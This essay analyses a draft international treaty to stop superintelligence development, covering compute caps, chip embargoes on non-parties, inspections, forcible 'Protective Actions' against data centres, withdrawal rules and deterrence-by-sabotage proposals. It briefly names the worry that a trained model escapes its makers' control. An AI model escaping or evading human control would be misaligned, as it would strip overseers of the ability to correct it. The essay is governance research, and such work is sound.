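The cap is low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous, and because better methods get more out of each operation every year. They argue that if research into those methods continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, so the draft restricts that research too.

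Within 120 days, parties would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to declared sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored because Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the cap, even on optimistic assumptions about the chips' speed.

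The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. A French or Indian laboratory would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties, and France and India might well stay out for that reason alone. Scher and colleagues allow for more Council members but leave the choice of members to the negotiators.

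### What parties would withhold from outsiders

Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and states that "Non-Parties are denied such access". A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, so a non-party could keep using the chips it already had without breaking any rule. Parties therefore have to deny access by refusing sales, which Article VI covers.

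Under Article VI, parties refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. They also need the inspectorate's approval to sell non-parties any other chip made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. Phones, laptops and many cars use these chips, and few economies could do without them, so withholding them would put much more pressure on a non-party than an embargo on AI chips. Refusing to sell them would be lawful as retorsion where no trade agreement requires the sale, but it would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI.

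Customers in a non-party state could still rent AI chips remotely from data centres in the parties' territory, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues note that parties could stop these rentals too. Allowing them seems wiser, since a government whose companies depend on rented chips has something to lose by starting a forbidden programme.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join the agreement. Article VI, read literally, would then lead the Netherlands to stop selling Taiwan chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

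Article VIII, which deals with knowledge, bars parties from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying tools and chips for it. Scher and colleagues wanted to cover work split between countries, such as a company in one state that hires someone in a second state to operate chips in a third. If the third state were a non-party, the other two would still have to stop their share.

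This would deprive outsiders of a lot, because much AI research is now public. It would not stop an outsider's own researchers from continuing their work, and people who already knew the methods could take them abroad.

### Intelligence and inspections

Under Article X, parties use satellites and other intelligence methods to check on one another. They promise not to hide their activities from this monitoring, but non-parties make no such promise. Parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties. Scher and colleagues left this optional because they think any state that fears superintelligence will look for such work anyway.

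The article's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful against non-member states than its provisions on intelligence. It covers anyone who reports, in good faith, an activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, and it requires member states to offer these people and their families asylum. An engineer at a secret laboratory in a non-member state could flee to a member state and describe what the chips were doing, which satellites cannot show. Member states can offer asylum without the cooperation of the engineer's government, but the engineer would have to leave the country first because the ban on retaliation binds only member states.

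Inspections depend much more on consent. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. The word "nation" could include a non-party, but no wording in the treaty can create a duty for one. Lawyers had the same argument about the word "States" in the Fish Stocks Agreement. Other paragraphs suggest that Scher and colleagues meant parties, because the inspected party helps choose the inspectors and no party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. If satellite images pointed to a secret training site in a non-party, the Council could ask for an explanation or a visit, and the government could refuse both.

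The United States and China could also each veto a challenge inspection of their own sites, because the Council must approve every such inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, it takes a large majority to stop an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring at declared sites, but challenge inspections are meant to reach undeclared ones.

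Under Article XI's dispute procedure, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Only parties can file complaints or be required to answer them, so a non-party whose data centre a party had bombed could not use the procedure. It could turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes, or to the International Court of Justice, whose compulsory jurisdiction neither of them accepts.

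### Force against any state

Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a training run, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, parties must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

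MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. A party could meet this duty by doing nothing, but would probably breach it by selling air defences to a state threatened with attack.

A party could also invoke Article XII quite easily. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without the inspectorate's approval is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A non-party that repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can already download, would fall under this presumption. Bombing its data centre would plainly be disproportionate, but the party that wants to attack is the first to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. It normally needs consensus, so the United States or China could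 probably prevent a finding against itself.

Article XII applies to a non-party that acts "in violation of" several other articles, but a state that has not joined the treaty cannot violate it. Describing the conduct itself would correct this slip in the wording.

Scher and colleagues justify Article XII as self-defence. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, and that the threat could develop too fast for anyone to wait until it does harm. They add that frightened governments would act in any case, so a treaty should state when they may do so and set limits. They also think deterrence works better if everyone knows which actions would trigger a response.

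The argument about openness is a good one. The legal argument is much weaker. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis of sabotage in the AI race, lists only three situations in which a state may use force against another:

- the other state consents;
- the Security Council authorises it under Chapter VII;
- the state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack. The government that does it may intend no harm, and Scher and colleagues worry most that the model would escape its makers' control. That danger is hard to call imminent when nobody can say which training run, if any, would produce a superintelligence. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, describe even pre-emptive strikes on nuclear sites, where the weapon is familiar, as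 very controversial in international law.

By joining, parties could be said to have consented in advance to protective actions on their territory. Lawyers would dispute how far such consent can go, and a government could try to withdraw it just before an attack. A non-party has given no such consent, and the treaty cannot supply a legal basis for these actions either, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties.

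As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states are willing to use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The last one also weakens the case for force, because Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an earlier call for force against data centres, raised a similar legal objection about Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak. The commenter thought Israel had been right to attack, but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The commenter added that states had never signed an agreement of this kind against nuclear weapons, which still spread less than many experts had feared.

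The parties would also promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression and not to retaliate. A non-party has made no such promise. If a party bombed a non-party's data centre, the non-party would have suffered an armed attack, and Article 51 of the UN Charter would allow it to defend itself and ask its allies for help. An ally that had joined the treaty would have to choose between the alliance and its promise not to retaliate. If the non-party had nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to prevent.

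Data centres are vulnerable to attack. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes reports from March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. This was believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the large American cloud companies. But a strike can come too late to stop a model if its owners have already copied it to another site.

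The parties could lawfully use force if the Security Council authorised it. With China and the United States both in the treaty, the parties would hold two of the five vetoes, but they would still need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several steps to try before military action. Its legal basis would be much stronger if it required the Council's approval for any such action, although Russia could then veto action against itself.

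### Leaving the treaty

A party may leave the treaty on the same grounds as under the NPT, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must hand over or destroy its chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit. After it leaves, other states may still take protective actions against it.

This improves on the NPT, which allows a state to follow the rules until its last day and leave with everything it has built. A state that complied with the treaty while withdrawing would have no chips left to train AI with. If it gave notice under Article XV but kept its chips, it would be breaking the treaty while still bound by it. It would remain responsible for that breach after leaving, so the other parties could take countermeasures against it, though not military ones.

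Neither the United States nor China seems at all likely to comply if it withdrew. The United States, for example, would have to give up nearly all its AI chips or put them under arrangements approved by a Council whose only remaining member might be China. Scher and colleagues say North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how hard it is to prevent withdrawals, and they mention stronger methods that the draft does not use. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

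Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much shorter notice period for withdrawal. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined a treaty that caps training, while another state with weaker but significant AI abilities has not. That state then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to be able to leave and resume their own work before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is fairly short, as only 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had a shorter period.

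If an outsider could build that quickly, MIRI's 12-month withdrawal period would leave a party bound for eight months after the outsider had opened its data centre. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that the parties should stop the outsider instead of racing it. The two periods differ because Finke worries that responsible states will be stuck in the treaty while another state overtakes them, whereas MIRI worries that a party will leave in order to race.

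Finke's calculation also depends on a cap high enough that a run at the limit needs roughly the capacity of one frontier data centre. A run at MIRI's cap needs only about 1,000 H100s for 12 days, and an outsider could put those in an existing building. Even four months' notice would then be too long to keep the parties ahead. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall, and that good monitoring might give the parties advance warning of an outsider's expansion.

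If no such outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the law of treaties, a party to a treaty without one can normally leave only if all the others agree, or if the parties evidently meant to allow it. A party could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the most likely example would be a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building better AI than the signatories. That plea is hard to win because the change must radically transform what the treaty requires. Finke supports leaving out the clause by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but this is an odd example because that treaty allowed states to leave, and Japan eventually did.

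### How outsiders could undermine a halt

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up within about six months. If both countries stopped, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes in a separate post on states outside the agreement how such a state could undermine it even without building superintelligence itself.

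Scher and colleagues think that researchers moving abroad would make all the other problems worse. They put the technical staff of the leading companies at around 5,000, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to advancing frontier AI. If even a few of those critical researchers moved to a country outside the treaty, that country's AI programme could improve a great deal.

A party might also cheat by secretly moving forbidden research to a friendly non-party, where inspectors have no right to go. Even the suspicion that others were doing this would damage trust among the parties.

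Companies in states outside the agreement would not have to pay for inspections and could offer more capable models, so competitors elsewhere would press their own governments to stay out too. Outsiders could also keep improving chips and training methods, which would gradually reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. Monitoring even a harmless outsider costs money, and the cost per party is highest at the start, when there are few parties and many outsiders.

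The team's main reply is that most of these problems disappear if outsiders have no chips. A coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would control nearly every step of chip production, so no other country could make state-of-the-art chips. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete. To discourage researchers from relocating, the team proposes well-paid work on safer projects at home and the threat of arrest for those who do dangerous research abroad. Whistleblowers and interviews with researchers would help expose hidden partnerships. Parties would ban AI services from non-parties to protect their own companies from being undercut. States that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

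These replies are fairly convincing for a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which needs the chips and would gain little by holding out. The threat of arrest is weaker than it sounds, because a non-party has no duty to hand anyone over, and researchers who moved there and never returned home would be safe. Old chips also take time to wear out, and training methods improve meanwhile. The team accepts that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a country with few chips. It may take less time for a state that receives trained researchers and already has a good model to start from.

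### If China or the United States stays out

Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable without both China and the United States. Their draft depends on both, since every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations needs written approval from inspectors of both countries. If either did not join, the parties would have to rewrite that rule before anyone could train a medium-sized model.

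If China stayed out, the parties could refuse to sell it chips, as the United States and its allies already do in part, but this would not keep China below the cap. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, Huawei's expected output for 2026, equal to about 750,000 H100s, could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under an hour. A thousandth of those chips would need about 16 days. The embargo would also no longer keep China behind American companies, because they would have stopped advancing.

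If the United States stayed out, the parties could withhold little from it, because American companies already own most of the world's AI chips. China would then have little reason to halt its own programme.

The draft can help China and the United States restrain each other and everyone else, but if one of them does not join, it has no workable way to restrain that country. Military action against either would risk nuclear war, so neither would find the threat very credible in peacetime. A cyberattack would be a more credible threat, but the target could find the damage, repair it and try again.

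A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong would begin without the superpowers. Middle powers would form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press other states, including the superpowers, to accept rules like those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. Middle powers have a strong motive, since they have little control over a danger that would kill their people too. But the United States could threaten the members one at a time and offer each a good deal for leaving. Heavy penalties for leaving would help hold the coalition together, but they would also discourage governments from joining.

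Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to sign the full treaty at once. They describe a possible route that starts with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between officials, exchanges of information and tests of verification methods. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Negotiations on binding limits would begin in the third stage, and the treaty would take effect only in the fourth.

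### When a leading state would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in verification, use a simple model to ask when a state would prefer such an agreement to a race. There are two rival powers. If both keep to the agreement, each gets a payoff of 1. If they race, there is some chance *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise one of them wins and gets *W*, and the loser gets 0. A state whose chance of winning is *p* prefers the agreement if

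*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%. They mainly use this condition to ask whether a party would cheat. It also applies to the decision to join, but a state that is well ahead starts with a higher chance of winning. The table uses the condition to calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the leader to prefer joining.

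| Leader's chance of winning | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Joins at any risk | More than 17% |
| 70% | More than 5% | More than 29% |
| 80% | More than 17% | More than 38% |
| 90% | More than 26% | More than 44% |

Aarne and Petrie say that, given plausible values, joining may still make sense for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. This holds for some values, but not for those in their own example, where racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and joining is worth 1. For joining to make sense there, the leader would have to put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% instead of 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

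The weaker side could make up the difference. With a 20% chance of winning, it can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it has a lot to gain from an agreement and could make concessions and still benefit. China, for example, might accept a smaller share of the permitted computing power. The leader in this example would need only slightly more than 0.08 on top of its normal payoff.

The model has no states outside the agreement, and adding one makes it harder to persuade the leader to join. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an outsider causes a catastrophe even if both powers keep their promises, so that cooperation is worth 0.9 instead of 1. With the other values from the example, the leader would join only if its chance of winning were below 67%, compared with 74% before. The two powers would therefore have a reason to deal with outsiders before either gave up its lead.

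In the model, losing the race is also no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines, which makes racing more attractive than their figures suggest. The largest uncertainty is what the leading state's government believes. A government that thinks victory is nearly certain and the risk is small will not join on equal terms.

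### Deterrence by sabotage, without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty, so no state is outside it. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. Because every government expects this, each should be deterred from seeking such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks. They argue that states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's AI projects, and that the task is to keep that situation stable.

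Unlike a ban on chip sales, the threat could reach China or the United States. A government would not need to prove that its rival had broken any obligation. But the general rules on force would still apply, so an attack that amounted to a use of force would raise the same legal problems as one under Article XII.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, set out what this kind of deterrence requires. There must be clear red lines that other states can monitor. A state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, perhaps repeatedly, because a sabotaged project can start again. Large training runs would be fairly easy to disrupt, but governments may not develop the methods in time.

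Projects must also be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage them. A company that improved its defences against theft could weaken the deterrence without meaning to.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, which it prefers to a race because deterrence slows both sides down while a race speeds them up. But it warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, and the paper calls the result "a dangerously unstable situation".

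The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) objects that some governments and companies may be so sure of winning that no threat will deter them. It argues that states should instead make superintelligence impossible to build, and compares this to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. The comparison helps explain why rivals might cooperate, but in 1941 both allies could see the enemy. The essay concedes that the threat from AI is not yet as clear and does not come from a hostile state.

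MIRI's draft also relies on deterrence, since its protective actions are largely a threat of sabotage. Its advantage over MAIM is that the red lines would be published numbers, and inspectors could reassure each side that the other was keeping to them. Under MAIM, a government would have to guess from intelligence how close its rival was, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Under either plan, other governments would have to make the same guesses about a non-party with no inspectors on its territory.
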